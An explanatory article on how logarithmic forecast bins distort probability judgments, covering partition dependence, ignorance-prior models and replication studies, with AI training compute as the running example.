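# How logarithmic bins shape forecasts of highly uncertain quantities

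## What order-of-magnitude bins are and why forecasters use them

Order-of-magnitude bins, also called logarithmic bins, are ranges that each span the same number of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A set of bins might run from 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000 and 10,000 to 100,000. Forecasters use them for quantities that could be thousands or millions of times larger or smaller than a best guess, such as the size of an epidemic, the death toll of a catastrophe or the computing power that a future technology will need. The forecaster divides 100% of the probability among bins that somebody else has usually chosen, and that choice can affect the forecast.

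### A quantity that spans twelve powers of ten

The computation needed to train an advanced AI system is a good example. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how many FLOP it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For models built like today's neural networks, her median estimates ran from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, depending on how much experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, she said the full range of her model's answer spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

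In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) addressed part of that spread by asking how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI. That is a trillion times the roughly 10^23 FLOP DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

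Suppose a forecaster has to spread probability between 10^23 and 10^35 FLOP. Ten bins of equal width would each be about 10^34 FLOP wide. The lowest bin would then cover eleven of the twelve orders of magnitude, so a forecaster who expected 10^26 would give the same answer as one who expected 10^33. Equal-width bins narrow enough to separate 10^23 from 2 × 10^23 would number about a trillion.

A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios. The step from 10^23 to 10^25 is as long as the step from 10^33 to 10^35 because both are a factor of 100, and six bins of that width cover the range from 10^23 to 10^35. On a linear scale, the same bins have very unequal widths, and the top one contains 99% of the values below 10^35.

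A forecast that looks symmetrical on a logarithmic scale can be heavily skewed in ordinary numbers, and the skew grows quickly with the uncertainty. For example, a bell curve centred on 10^29 FLOP with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, but in ordinary numbers it peaks near the bottom and has a very long right tail. If s is the standard deviation in powers of ten and σ = s × ln 10, the peak is at the median times e^(−σ²) and the mean is at the median times e^(σ²/2). With s = 1, the peak is about 200 times smaller than the median and the mean is about 14 times larger. With s = 0.3, roughly a factor of two either way, the peak is only 1.6 times smaller than the median.

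### One belief in two formats

A density forecast assigns a probability to every bin, and the probabilities add up to 100%. *Mixture Distributions for Probabilistic Forecasts of Disease Outbreaks* (Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which researchers choose the possible range and divide it into K bins, and forecasters supply a probability for each. Adding the probabilities from the lowest bin up to a given bin gives the chance that the quantity falls below that bin's upper limit.

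Order-of-magnitude bins are a fixed-value format, in which the forecaster is given values and supplies probabilities. In a quantile format, the forecaster is given probabilities and supplies the matching values. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues used both formats to ask people about the dollar's value in Russian rubles on May 31, 2024. The fixed-value version had five bins, from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95". The quantile version asked for the values that the exchange rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding.

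Here is an invented belief about the FLOP question, written both ways.

| Bin (FLOP) | Probability supplied | Running total | Same belief as a quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^23 | 5% | 5% | 5% quantile: 10^23 |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | 7% | 12% | – |
| 10^25 to 10^27 | 13% | 25% | 25% quantile: 10^27 |
| 10^27 to 10^29 | 25% | 50% | Median: 10^29 |
| 10^29 to 10^31 | 25% | 75% | 75% quantile: 10^31 |
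| 10^31 to 10^33 | 13% | 88% | – |
| 10^33 to 10^35 | 7% | 95% | 95% quantile: 10^35 |
| Above 10^35 | 5% | 100% | – |

Kokotajlo relies on the same equivalence when he treats a 50% answer to "10^35 FLOP or less?" as a median of 10^35 FLOP. He estimates that a forecaster who answers 80% should expect transformative AI roughly ten years sooner than one who answers 50%.

The two formats match neatly in the table because the quantiles fall on bin edges. When they don't, an analyst has to guess how the probability is distributed within a bin. Half the probability between 10^29 and 10^31 lies below 10^30 if it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, but below about 5 × 10^30 if it is spread evenly on a linear scale. People's answers in the two formats may also contradict each other, so researchers have run trials comparing the formats.

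Bins and quantiles are both widely used. The US Centers for Disease Control collected bin forecasts in the early years of its influenza forecasting contest and, as Wadsworth and colleagues recount, has taken quantiles since the 2021–22 season. Bins can record a forecast of almost any shape, and organisers can score these forecasts with standard rules and average them across forecasters. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, writes that experts find it easy to place counters in bins, especially if they already know what a probability curve is.

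The outermost rows of the table are open-ended bins. They let the forecast cover every possible value, but they record only how much probability lies beyond the table's limits, not how far beyond. If the 5% above 10^35 FLOP all sat at 10^40 instead of 10^36, the mean of the forecast would rise nearly 10,000-fold while every number in the table stayed the same. Cotra faced this problem when she put about 10% on the possibility that training would take more computation than any of her hypotheses predicted. She had no way to estimate how much more, so she drew an arbitrary placeholder curve and, in calculating dates, assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. The forecasting platform Metaculus similarly collects the total probability beyond each end of a question's range but not how it is distributed there, according to the site's *Scores FAQ*.

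### What the question writer decides

On the prediction market site Manifold, for example, *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model* asked about the best model with freely available weights on July 1, 2025, and offered eleven bins. Its writer, like anyone who sets such a question, had to settle the following.

- The lowest and highest limits. Manifold's were 10^24 and 10^29 FLOP, with an open-ended bin beyond each. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a range should cover most possible outcomes and not just the likeliest, but be no wider than it needs to be, and writers should leave a bound open if there is even a small chance of a value beyond it. A shorter instruction in Metaculus' *Question Template* is "possible range, not probable range". For a quantity as uncertain as Cotra's, two careful writers could follow this advice and end up many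 orders of magnitude apart.
- The width of the bins. Manifold's were half an order of magnitude wide, a factor of about three. Those in the table above are two orders wide.
- The number of bins. Once the writer has fixed the limits and the width, the number follows: twelve orders of magnitude make six bins at two orders each, or 24 at half an order each. A writer who wants a short form therefore has to accept wide bins or a narrow range. The bins also have to join up. Manifold's list has none from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would fall outside every option.
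- Where the centre falls. On a logarithmic scale the midpoint between 10^24 and 10^29 is about 3 × 10^26, and on a linear scale it would be about 5 × 10^28. Forecasters may take the middle of the form as a hint about what is normal.
- Which reference numbers appear on the page. These include past records, costs and any threshold in the question itself. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, for instance, has a single threshold of 10^27 FLOP, which amounts to two open-ended bins. The limits of the bins are reference numbers too, so no fixed-value form is free of them.

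### Anchoring, range effects and partition dependence

Psychologists distinguish several ways such choices can change an answer. Three matter most here, and changing one thing at a time in the table's eight-bin FLOP form helps to tell them apart.

Anchoring happens when a number people have already seen pulls their estimate towards it. For example, two groups could forecast with the same eight bins, with AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP printed above the bins for one group and a figure of 10^41 for the other. If the second group gives higher forecasts, the printed number has acted as an anchor. O'Hagan saw this pattern when he asked people on his training courses for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that they had more than 2 million. People who were asked about 8 million first gave higher average probabilities for both, with about 90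 people in each group.

A range effect is a change in answers caused by where the response scale starts, ends or is centred. For example, if eight bins kept their widths but all moved up by four orders of magnitude, so that the middle of the scale went from 10^29 to 10^33, a range effect would raise the forecasts too. In experiments on inflation forecasts in the United States and Germany, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) found that answers shifted when the scale was shifted, and narrowed or widened when it was compressed or expanded.

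Partition dependence is the tendency of people's probability judgments for the same event to change with how the outcomes are divided. If only the bin from 10^33 to 10^35 were split in two, with the limits unchanged, the two halves would together describe the same event as the old bin, but partition dependence would lead people to give them more probability in total. O'Hagan tested this with China's medal count at the next Summer Olympics. People gave "less than 60" an average probability of 0.077 when it was one category and a total of 0.104 when it was split into two, though he cautions that the sample was small. He calls the effect a "range–frequency compromise", which is easy to confuse with range effects.

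Real redesigns rarely isolate one effect. Moving a scale upward also changes which values share a bin and shows the reader new numbers, so all three changes may contribute to a different answer.

Forecasters are well calibrated if, over many questions, the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time and their 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time. Overprecision is the habit of stating distributions that are too narrow, so the truth falls outside their intervals too often. In some of the studies that O'Hagan reviews, perhaps as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. One reason may be that people hear "95%" as "very likely". When O'Hagan asked course participants for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey, their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or "almost sure" of.

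Bins that span many orders of magnitude may have the opposite effect, by leading people to put some probability on values they would never have mentioned unprompted. The two errors could partly cancel. A forecast might then look well calibrated even though its width came from the bins rather than from the forecaster's knowledge.

### How little of the evidence is about logarithmic bins

Few studies have randomly assigned people to different sets of logarithmic bins. The medal counts and inflation rates above are on linear scales, and other well-known experiments use categories without numbers. Much of the case for worrying about order-of-magnitude bins is therefore inferred from other kinds of question. The inference is reasonable because the definition of partition dependence doesn't require a linear scale, but the size of the effect could well differ when each bin is a hundred times wider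 than the one below.

Some of the closest field evidence comes from the 2022 mpox outbreak. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 people on Metaculus. Some questions used a logarithmic scale and others an ordinary one. Metaculus forecasters shape a smooth curve instead of filling in bins, so the study is evidence about logarithmic scales but not about dividing them into bins. The forecasts on logarithmic questions were heavily right-skewed once converted to ordinary numbers, and they stayed wide as the deadline approached. A week before the deadline for Canada's cumulative total, the crowd's combined forecast still gave a 10% chance of 38 cases or fewer, although Canada had already reported 260.

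The logarithmic forecasts nevertheless tended to score better. Most people had underestimated the outbreak, and the long right tail happened to reach the true values. McAndrew and colleagues suspect that many forecasters never intended such a tail, but their study could not test this because it used the logarithmic and ordinary scales for different questions. They call for a randomised study that asks the same questions on both scales.

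## Why the choice of bins can change the answer

A leading explanation for partition dependence is that people start by treating every bin as equally likely and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggested that a typical forecaster does this, and called the starting point an "ignorance prior". The ignorance prior for each bin is one-sixth on a form with six bins and one-tenth on a form with ten, even though the quantity is the same.

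### The linear model

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, expressed this idea as a weighted average:

reported probability = λ × (listed bins in the event ÷ all bins) + (1 − λ) × the forecaster's own probability

The event can be one bin or several. The weight λ measures how strongly a forecast is pulled towards equal probabilities. A forecaster with λ = 0 reports what they believe, and one with λ = 1 assigns the same probability to every bin.

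With an illustrative λ of 0.3 and the eight-bin FLOP form from the previous section, a forecaster who privately gives 7% to the bin from 10^33 to 10^35 would report 0.3 × 1/8 + 0.7 × 0.07, or 8.7%. If the question writer splits that bin in two, the same range covers two of nine bins and the reported total rises to 11.6%. The increase would be the same 2.9 percentage points if the forecaster's own probability were 0.1% or 40%, so the distortion is proportionally largest for unlikely events. With six bins and the same λ, the model also gives every bin at least 5%, however unlikely the forecaster thinks it is.

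The formula uses only the number of bins, so a bin that covers one order of magnitude counts as much as one that covers ten or one that is open-ended. Moving a grid upward therefore raises the forecast if it puts more of the listed bins above the value of interest. Partition dependence alone can thus produce what looks like a range effect.

The size of λ probably depends on how much the forecaster knows. Fox and Clemen found that the bias decreased with knowledge of the subject, although leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Enke and Graeber (2019), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, similarly argue that people who are unsure of the best answer act as if they compress probabilities towards an ignorance prior. Forecasters tend to use order-of-magnitude bins when they know little, so the pull could be strong when they use them. This is an inference, since neither finding concerns such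 bins.

People may also start from different bins than those on the page. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* gives the example of a contest with an unfamiliar scoring system. Asking whether the winner will score below 50 suggests two possibilities, below and above, while asking whether the winner will score between 50 and 100 suggests three, below, within and above the range. The wording of a question can therefore suggest an ignorance prior even when no bins are shown.

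### Why differences between answers are more reliable

In Clemen and Ulu's model, adding a given range of values to any event raises its reported probability by the same amount, as long as the event is neither impossible beforehand nor certain afterward. This property is called interior additivity.

Suppose a forecaster believes that some future system's training compute will be 10^x FLOP, where x is normally distributed with mean 28 and standard deviation 2. An interviewer asks two separate yes-or-no questions, one for the chance that the compute is below 10^26 FLOP and one for the chance that it is below 10^28. The forecaster's own probabilities are 15.9% and 50%. With λ = 0.3, the model takes 70% of each probability and adds 15 percentage points, which is 0.3 split equally between the two possible answers. The forecaster therefore reports 26.1% and 50%.

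The two answers differ by 23.9 points. That is 70% of the 34.1% that the forecaster really gives to the range from 10^26 to 10^28, because the extra 15 points in each answer cancel. If the interviewer asked about that range directly, a forecaster who thinks in terms of "inside or outside" would report 38.9%, while one who thinks of "below, inside or above" would report 33.9%.

Differences between probabilities inside the scale all shrink by the same factor, so their proportions stay correct. Clemen and Ulu based a method for reducing partition dependence on this property. The property fails at the ends of the scale, where an impossible event gets 0% but a barely possible one gets just over 15%.

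Asking a series of questions may introduce its own bias, because people remember their earlier answers. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) extended the linear model by adding two anchors taken from answers to previous questions. If those anchors are strong, the differences between successive answers reflect the anchors as well as people's beliefs.

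### Support theory and the power model

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, had already offered another explanation for why splitting a category raises its total. In their theory, each description of an event has some "support", meaning strength of evidence in the judge's mind. Its judged probability is that support divided by the total support for all the listed alternatives. A whole category has at most as much support as its parts combined, and usually less.

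For example, suppose "above 10^32 FLOP" has 10 units of support and everything else has 90, so the judged probability of exceeding 10^32 is 10%. If the writer splits the upper category into "10^32 to 10^34" and "above 10^34", and these have 8 and 5 units, the probability rises to 13 out of 103, or 12.6%. Splitting the alternatives instead would lower it.

The parts may gain support because naming them draws attention to possibilities people had overlooked. For example, people asked about deaths from "natural causes" may not think of every disease. This explanation is less obvious for numbers, because anyone who reads "10^32 to 10^36" knows that 10^34 is included. An ignorance prior can explain the effect without assuming that people overlooked anything, so it is the more natural explanation for numerical bins.

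Support theory leaves open how much the total will rise. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, narrows this down by assuming that the forecaster wants to report something close to their belief but also prefers to stay noncommittal. Each bin's reported probability is then proportional to the forecaster's own probability raised to some power. A power of 1 reproduces the belief, and a power of 0 gives every bin the same probability. Powers between 0 and 1 satisfy support theory.

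People flatten their forecasts in both this power model and the linear model, but the two models differ on very unlikely bins. The linear model gives such a bin a probability of at least λ ÷ K, where K is the number of bins, while the power model's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero if the forecaster thinks the bin is unlikely enough. The two models can therefore give quite different answers when the bins extend far beyond what the forecaster thinks plausible.

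### Equal probability on which scale?

The traditional argument for an ignorance prior is the principle of indifference, or principle of insufficient reason. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes this principle as assigning probability 1/K to each of K mutually exclusive events when nothing is known about their likelihood. The events are obvious for a die, but a continuous quantity has no natural list of events, so someone has to choose how to divide it.

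Suppose all we know is that a quantity lies between 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP. Six bins of one order of magnitude each, with equal probabilities, give a probability of 1/6 to values above 10^29. A uniform distribution on the linear scale gives them 9/10, because nine-tenths of the numbers between 10^24 and 10^30 are above 10^29.

We could also ask how many such training runs could be done with 10^30 FLOP. The answer is between one and a million, and it is below ten if a run requires more than 10^29 FLOP. A uniform distribution over the number of runs puts the probability of such a high requirement at about 9 in a million. So someone who claims to know only the limits could say 90%, 17% or 0.0009%, depending on whether they spread probability evenly over the FLOP requirement, its logarithm or the number of runs.

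The 1/6 comes from a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to equal ratios. Its density is proportional to 1/x, so if a quantity is known to lie between L and U, the probability that it falls between a and b is log(b/a) ÷ log(U/L). Restating the quantity as its reciprocal or its square doesn't change the probabilities. Switching to the number of affordable runs, for example, only reverses the logarithmic scale. The log-uniform prior is therefore a sensible default for scale quantities, meaning positive quantities such as mass, cost or compute whose rough size is unknown.

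A log-uniform prior still depends on its limits. Widening its range from 20 to 40 orders of magnitude cuts the probability of each order from 5% to 2.5%. No log-uniform distribution can cover all positive numbers, because the total probability would be infinite.

People also disagree about what the limits justify. Suppose researchers know that a brute-force method would solve a problem with 10^20 times today's compute. A log-uniform prior spreads probability evenly over those 20 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance that the first four will be enough. A defender can argue that slow algorithms often turn out to have much faster variants, so the compute the slow method needs is evidence about how much better ones are likely to need. A critic can reply that the brute-force method itself is hopeless at 10^4 times today's compute, and that a different approach might succeed or fail for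 reasons unrelated to the distant limit. The log-uniform prior is easiest to defend as a starting point for someone who has no other evidence, and expert forecasters usually do have other evidence.

Assigning equal probability to every bin on a logarithmic form doesn't quite produce a log-uniform distribution, because some bins are open-ended. With four closed bins and two open-ended ones, this ignorance prior puts a third of the probability outside the stated limits, and would still do so if those limits were moved outward by ten orders of magnitude.

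### One belief on two grids

Suppose the forecaster with mean 28 and standard deviation 2 fills in two forms with different bins. Grid A has limits at 10^24, 10^26, 10^28, 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. Grid B has limits at 10^28, 10^30, 10^32, 10^34 and 10^36 FLOP. Both have four closed bins, each two orders of magnitude wide, and an open-ended bin at each end. With λ = 0.3, every bin starts with 5%, and the forecaster adds 70% of their own probability for that bin.

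| Range (FLOP) | Own probability | Reported on grid A | Reported on grid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^28 | 50.0% | 50.0% (three bins) | 40.0% (one bin) |
| 10^28 to 10^30 | 34.1% | 28.9% (one bin) | 28.9% (one bin) |
| 10^30 to 10^32 | 13.6% | 14.5% (one bin) | 14.5% (one bin) |
| Above 10^32 | 2.3% | 6.6% (one bin) | 16.6% (three bins) |

The forecaster believes there is a 2.3% chance of exceeding 10^32, because 32 is two standard deviations above 28. Grid A has one of its six bins above 10^32, so the reported probability is 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.7 × 0.0228 = 6.6%. Grid B has three of its six bins above 10^32, so the reported probability is 0.3 × 3/6 + 0.7 × 0.0228 = 16.6%. The two bins that appear on both grids receive the same probabilities on each. Switching from grid A to grid B only moves ten percentage points of probability from below 10^28 to above 10^32.

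The ignorance prior still affects a forecast made without a grid. The single-threshold question "above 10^32 FLOP?" would also produce 16.6%, because one of its two possible answers lies above the threshold.

The median changes less. On grid A it stays at 10^28, because the grid and the belief have the same centre. On grid B the lowest bin holds 40% of the probability and the next holds 28.9%, so the median lies 10/28.9 of the way through the second bin. If probability is spread evenly on the logarithmic scale within that bin, the median is about 10^28.7, which is about five times the forecaster's own median.

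The upper tail moves much further. The forecaster's own 95% quantile is 10^31.3, but on grid B it is about 10^36, where the top bin begins. Grid A has no definite 95% quantile, because 6.6% of the probability lies somewhere above its highest limit.

These results depend on the linear model, especially its 5% floor. The forecaster gives the two bins above 10^34 on grid B a combined probability of 0.13%, which the model raises to 10.1%. Suleymanov's power model also predicts a higher forecast on grid B, but a much smaller increase. With a power of about 0.52, it matches the linear model's 6.6% above 10^32 on grid A but gives only 9.6% on grid B.

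A forecaster's bias may also differ from one form to another. When Suleymanov fitted the power model to students' forecasts of ten coin tosses, the best single power across the forms was 0.69, but separate fits for each form gave powers from 0.05 on a three-bin form to 2.17 on a five-bin form. A power above 1 means that people exaggerated the differences between bins instead of flattening them.

### What the bins leave out

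Suppose an analyst wants the expected value of the forecast, for instance to estimate the average cost of a project. For a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the formula in the previous section gives an arithmetic mean of about 10^32.6 FLOP, roughly 40,000 times the median. The forecaster thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the true value will exceed this mean.

About 99.5% of this mean comes from values above 10^32, which all fall in one open-ended bin on grid A. About 73% comes from values above 10^36, which have a combined probability of about 3 in 100,000. An expected value calculated from grid A therefore depends mostly on where the analyst places the probability within the top bin.

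On grid B, even the most cautious choice, which puts all of the top bin's 5% at its lower limit of 10^36, gives an expected value of at least 5 × 10^34. That is over 100 times the mean of the forecaster's original belief. A bias of a few percentage points matters this much because the linear model raises the top bin's probability from 3 in 100,000 to 5 in 100.

The closed bins also require an assumption about how probability is spread within them. Spreading it evenly on the linear scale moves the grid B median from 10^28.7 to 10^29.5. On grid A, 10^31 falls in the middle of a bin, so the estimated chance of exceeding it is 13.8% with logarithmic interpolation and 19.8% with linear interpolation. The forecaster's own figure is 6.7%.

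A closed bin's contribution to the mean also depends on how probability is spread within it. A value from the bin between 10^30 and 10^32 averages 5 × 10^31 if probability is even on the linear scale and 2.1 × 10^31 if it is even on the logarithmic scale. Some analysts use the midpoint of the exponents, 10^31, which is lower still. Logarithmic interpolation usually makes more sense for a form with logarithmic bins, since linear interpolation puts nearly all of a bin's probability in its upper half on the logarithmic scale. A smooth curve through the bin totals avoids sudden jumps at the bin limits, but an analyst still has to choose its shape.

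### Noise and small samples

Flattened forecasts can also arise without any deliberate starting point. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes that people estimate a probability by counting relevant episodes in memory, and that they misread each episode with some small chance d. The average estimate of a true probability P is then (1 − 2d)P + d, which pulls estimates towards 1/2. Errors don't cancel out for rare events, because there are many more non-occurrences to mistake for occurrences than the other way round.

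If someone estimates the parts of an event separately, each estimate gets its own upward push. With n parts, the total exceeds the estimate for the whole event by (n − 1)d on average. For two events that together cover every possibility, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster judges each of six bins in this way, with d = 1/16, and then scales the results to total 100%. The average report exactly matches the linear model with λ = 0.3. A mental sampling model gives the same figure. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* proposes that people imagine a limited number of possible outcomes and combine the counts with a prior over the options. If a forecaster imagines 14 outcomes and adds one count to each of six bins, so that no bin is left at zero, the added counts make up 6 of the 20, or 30%.

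A test with more bins could distinguish the noisy-memory and sampling models from a linear model with a fixed λ. Splitting every bin on grid B in two would still leave half the bins above 10^32, so with a fixed λ of 0.3, the reported chance of exceeding 10^32 would stay at 16.6%. In the noisy-memory and sampling models, doubling the number of bins raises the effective λ from 0.30 to 0.46 and the reported chance to 24%. The sampling model also predicts that the bias should shrink as people imagine more possible outcomes. In the noisy-memory model, counting more episodes makes estimates less variable, but only a lower misreading rate d would reduce the average bias.

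In their main test, Costello and Watts added people's probability estimates for two events and subtracted their estimates for "both" and "either". The result was close to zero on average, as probability theory requires, even though the separate estimates were biased. A pull towards an ignorance prior of 1/2 would cancel in the same way, so this result can't show whether that pull or Costello and Watts's own explanation accounts for the bias.

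Careless answers can also produce the same averages. If 30% of respondents put equal probabilities in every bin and the rest report their beliefs exactly, the group's average forecast fits λ = 0.3 even though nobody has that λ. Researchers would have to look at individual answers to tell whether nearly everyone's forecast is somewhat too flat, as in the linear model, or a minority of completely flat forecasts accounts for the whole effect.

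### When the bins contain information

Respondents may also have a good reason to change their answers, because the person who designed the form may know something about the subject. A forecaster who sees limits from 10^28 to 10^36 might reasonably infer that the designer considers 10^32 an ordinary value.

Suppose our forecaster treats the centre of the grid as an estimate from another informed person, with a standard error of four orders of magnitude. The forecaster's belief has a standard deviation of two, so Bayes' rule gives it four times as much weight as that estimate. On grid B, the mean exponent rises from 28 to 28.8 and the standard deviation falls to about 1.8, which puts the chance of exceeding 10^32 at 3.7%. The linear model gives nearly the same median but a 16.6% chance. On grid A, whose centre agrees with the forecaster, the chance falls from 2.3% to 1.3%, whereas the linear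 model raises it to 6.6%. The tails of a forecast are therefore better evidence than its median of how the grid affected it.

An inference from the form should also be strongest when forecasters think an expert chose the bin limits, and disappear when they learn that a computer drew them at random. It should carry over to later questions without bins, because the forecaster has changed their mind. A pull towards equal probabilities could survive a warning that the grid is arbitrary, and it needn't affect answers in another format. Fox and Clemen concluded that such demand effects, in which people respond to what they think the questioner expects, could not fully account for partition dependence. They concluded the same about ambiguous categories and the greater prominence of events that the form mentions.

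How much a forecaster should rely on the bins depends on how the designer chose them. If an expert set the limits so that each bin was about equally likely, equal probabilities are a sensible starting point for a newcomer. If the designer picked round numbers, copied an old form or needed to fit the page, the bins provide almost no information about the quantity. If the designer followed Metaculus' advice to cover most possible outcomes, values outside the limits should be rare, so a forecaster who trusts the form should put much less than one-sixth in each open-ended bin. An expert who knows more than the designer has little reason to adjust a forecast because of the bins.

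## Experiments and market data on splitting and merging categories

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) ran one of the earliest experiments on merged categories. They showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that wouldn't start, and asked how often the cause would fall in each branch. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other people saw a pruned tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error.

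Many people must have forgotten causes that they couldn't see, because a tendency towards equal shares can't by itself explain a gap that large. The causes in question filled four of the seven branches on the full tree and one of the four on the pruned tree, so if people had given every branch the same share, the total for those causes would have dropped from 57% to 25%, or 32 percentage points. The actual drop was 33 points, even though answers on the full tree were far from equal. Numerical bins leave much less room for forgetting, so the fault-tree result probably overstates the effect of merging them.

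Fox and Clemen connected this older work to numerical forecasts. In the five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, partition dependence appeared for continuous variables as well as separate events.

### The hottest day of the week

The wording of a question can also change how many categories people consider, even when none are listed. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week". This wording suggests two possibilities, hotter or not, and an ignorance prior of 1/2. Others judged the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", which suggests seven possibilities and a prior of 1/7.

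The samples were small groups of American undergraduates and business students. In the first study, 94 people answered the Sunday question and two like it, about a women's lacrosse league and the best-performing share in the Dow Jones index. Under the many-outcome wording, 49% of answers matched the ignorance prior for that wording, compared with 19% under the two-outcome wording.

To check whether the many-outcome wording makes every event sound less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day would fall on a weekday. Here that wording has the higher prior, 5/7 instead of 1/2, and it produced the higher average answer, 72% against 61%. A third group of 73 people had some evidence. They learned that a company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, read part of a recommendation letter for one of them, and estimated her chances of an offer. The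 median was 40% with the two-outcome wording and 23% with the many-outcome wording.

A final study asked 144 participants to choose between a sure $10 and a bet that paid $50 if one named share outperformed every other in the index, instead of asking them for probabilities. Some participants would receive what they chose. The bet was chosen by 23% of those who read the two-outcome wording and 11% of those who read the other wording. This difference barely reached statistical significance in a one-sided test.

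### A replication with 603 people

Ding and Feldman repeated these four studies online in 2024 for *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned each of 603 Americans to one of the two wordings for all the questions, which everyone answered in random order. They had to change a few details, replacing General Motors, which had left the index, with IBM and telling participants that the lacrosse league had seven teams.

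The table shows their results. Effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and is positive when the difference is in the direction the ignorance priors predict. The last column is the weight λ that would produce this difference under Clemen and Ulu's linear model if everyone adopted the partition the wording suggested.

| Event | Ignorance priors (two outcomes / many) | Average answers (two outcomes / many) | Effect size in 2003 | Effect size in the replication | Implied λ |
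|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is hottest | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% | 0.55 (three items pooled) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% | as above | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| IBM is the best-performing share | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% | as above | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Applicant gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

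The weekday and job-offer effects clearly replicated, though the weekday effect was much smaller than in 2003. The Sunday effect replicated at less than half its original size. The lacrosse effect was weaker still, and was significant in a comparison of ranks (p = 0.021) but not of averages (p = 0.075). The IBM question showed no reliable effect. In the betting study, 21.0% took the bet under the two-outcome wording and 23.8% under the other, a non-significant difference opposite to the predicted direction.

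Ding and Feldman called the replication "mostly successful" because three of the four studies showed the effect. They had fixed that threshold in advance, but they decided only after seeing the data that two of the three items were enough for the first study to count and that the rank test would be decisive. If they had relied on averages, the first study would have failed and their own rule would have classed the overall result as mixed. The evidence for some partition dependence is still strong, because the weekday and job-offer effects were significant at p < 0.001 on both tests. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, the editor's recommendation that accompanied the peer review, Espinosa (2025) also judged the replication successful but with weaker effects. That verdict carries some weight because reviewers had accepted the plan before any data existed.

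The implied values of λ range from 0.04 to 0.47. The 0.3 used in the previous section's examples is within this range, but λ isn't a constant of human judgment. The estimates are also rough, because many people ignored the wording and chose their own partition. With the two-outcome wording of the Sunday question, 34% of people answered within five points of 1/7, while 19% answered close to 1/2. When a wording changes the partition for only some people, the average shift understates its effect on them.

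Individual answers also help show whether a slight average bias comes from everyone or from a few people giving completely flat answers. On the Sunday question, the share of people answering close to 1/2 was nine percentage points higher with the two-outcome wording. If those people would otherwise have answered 1/7, they account for about 3 points of the 5.3-point difference between the averages. By the same calculation, such answers explain only about a quarter of the weekday effect. Some people therefore seem to give the ignorance prior itself, while others move part of the way towards it.

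### Opposites, question order and ranges of probability

Fox and Rottenstreich's first study had also asked for the probability that each event would not happen. Ding and Feldman kept those questions and added matching ones about the weekday and the job offer. The wording had largely the same effects on these answers. For example, the average probability that the warmest day would not be a weekday was 45.2% with the two-outcome wording and 32.6% with the many-outcome wording. The probabilities people gave for an event happening and not happening added up to about 100% in nine of the ten combinations of item and wording. The exception was the IBM question with the many-outcome wording, where they totalled 93.5%. Checking that the probabilities add up to 100% would therefore have missed most of the bias.

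Question order may explain part of the IBM result. Among people who saw the IBM question first, the averages were 21.9% and 13.9%. The rank test passed the stricter threshold that Ding and Feldman had set for this analysis, but the comparison of averages didn't. Among everyone else, the effect was practically zero. Ding and Feldman concluded that order probably mattered very little, since the confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped. But the interval for those who saw the question first ran from 0.00 to 0.75, which includes the original effect size of 0.55.

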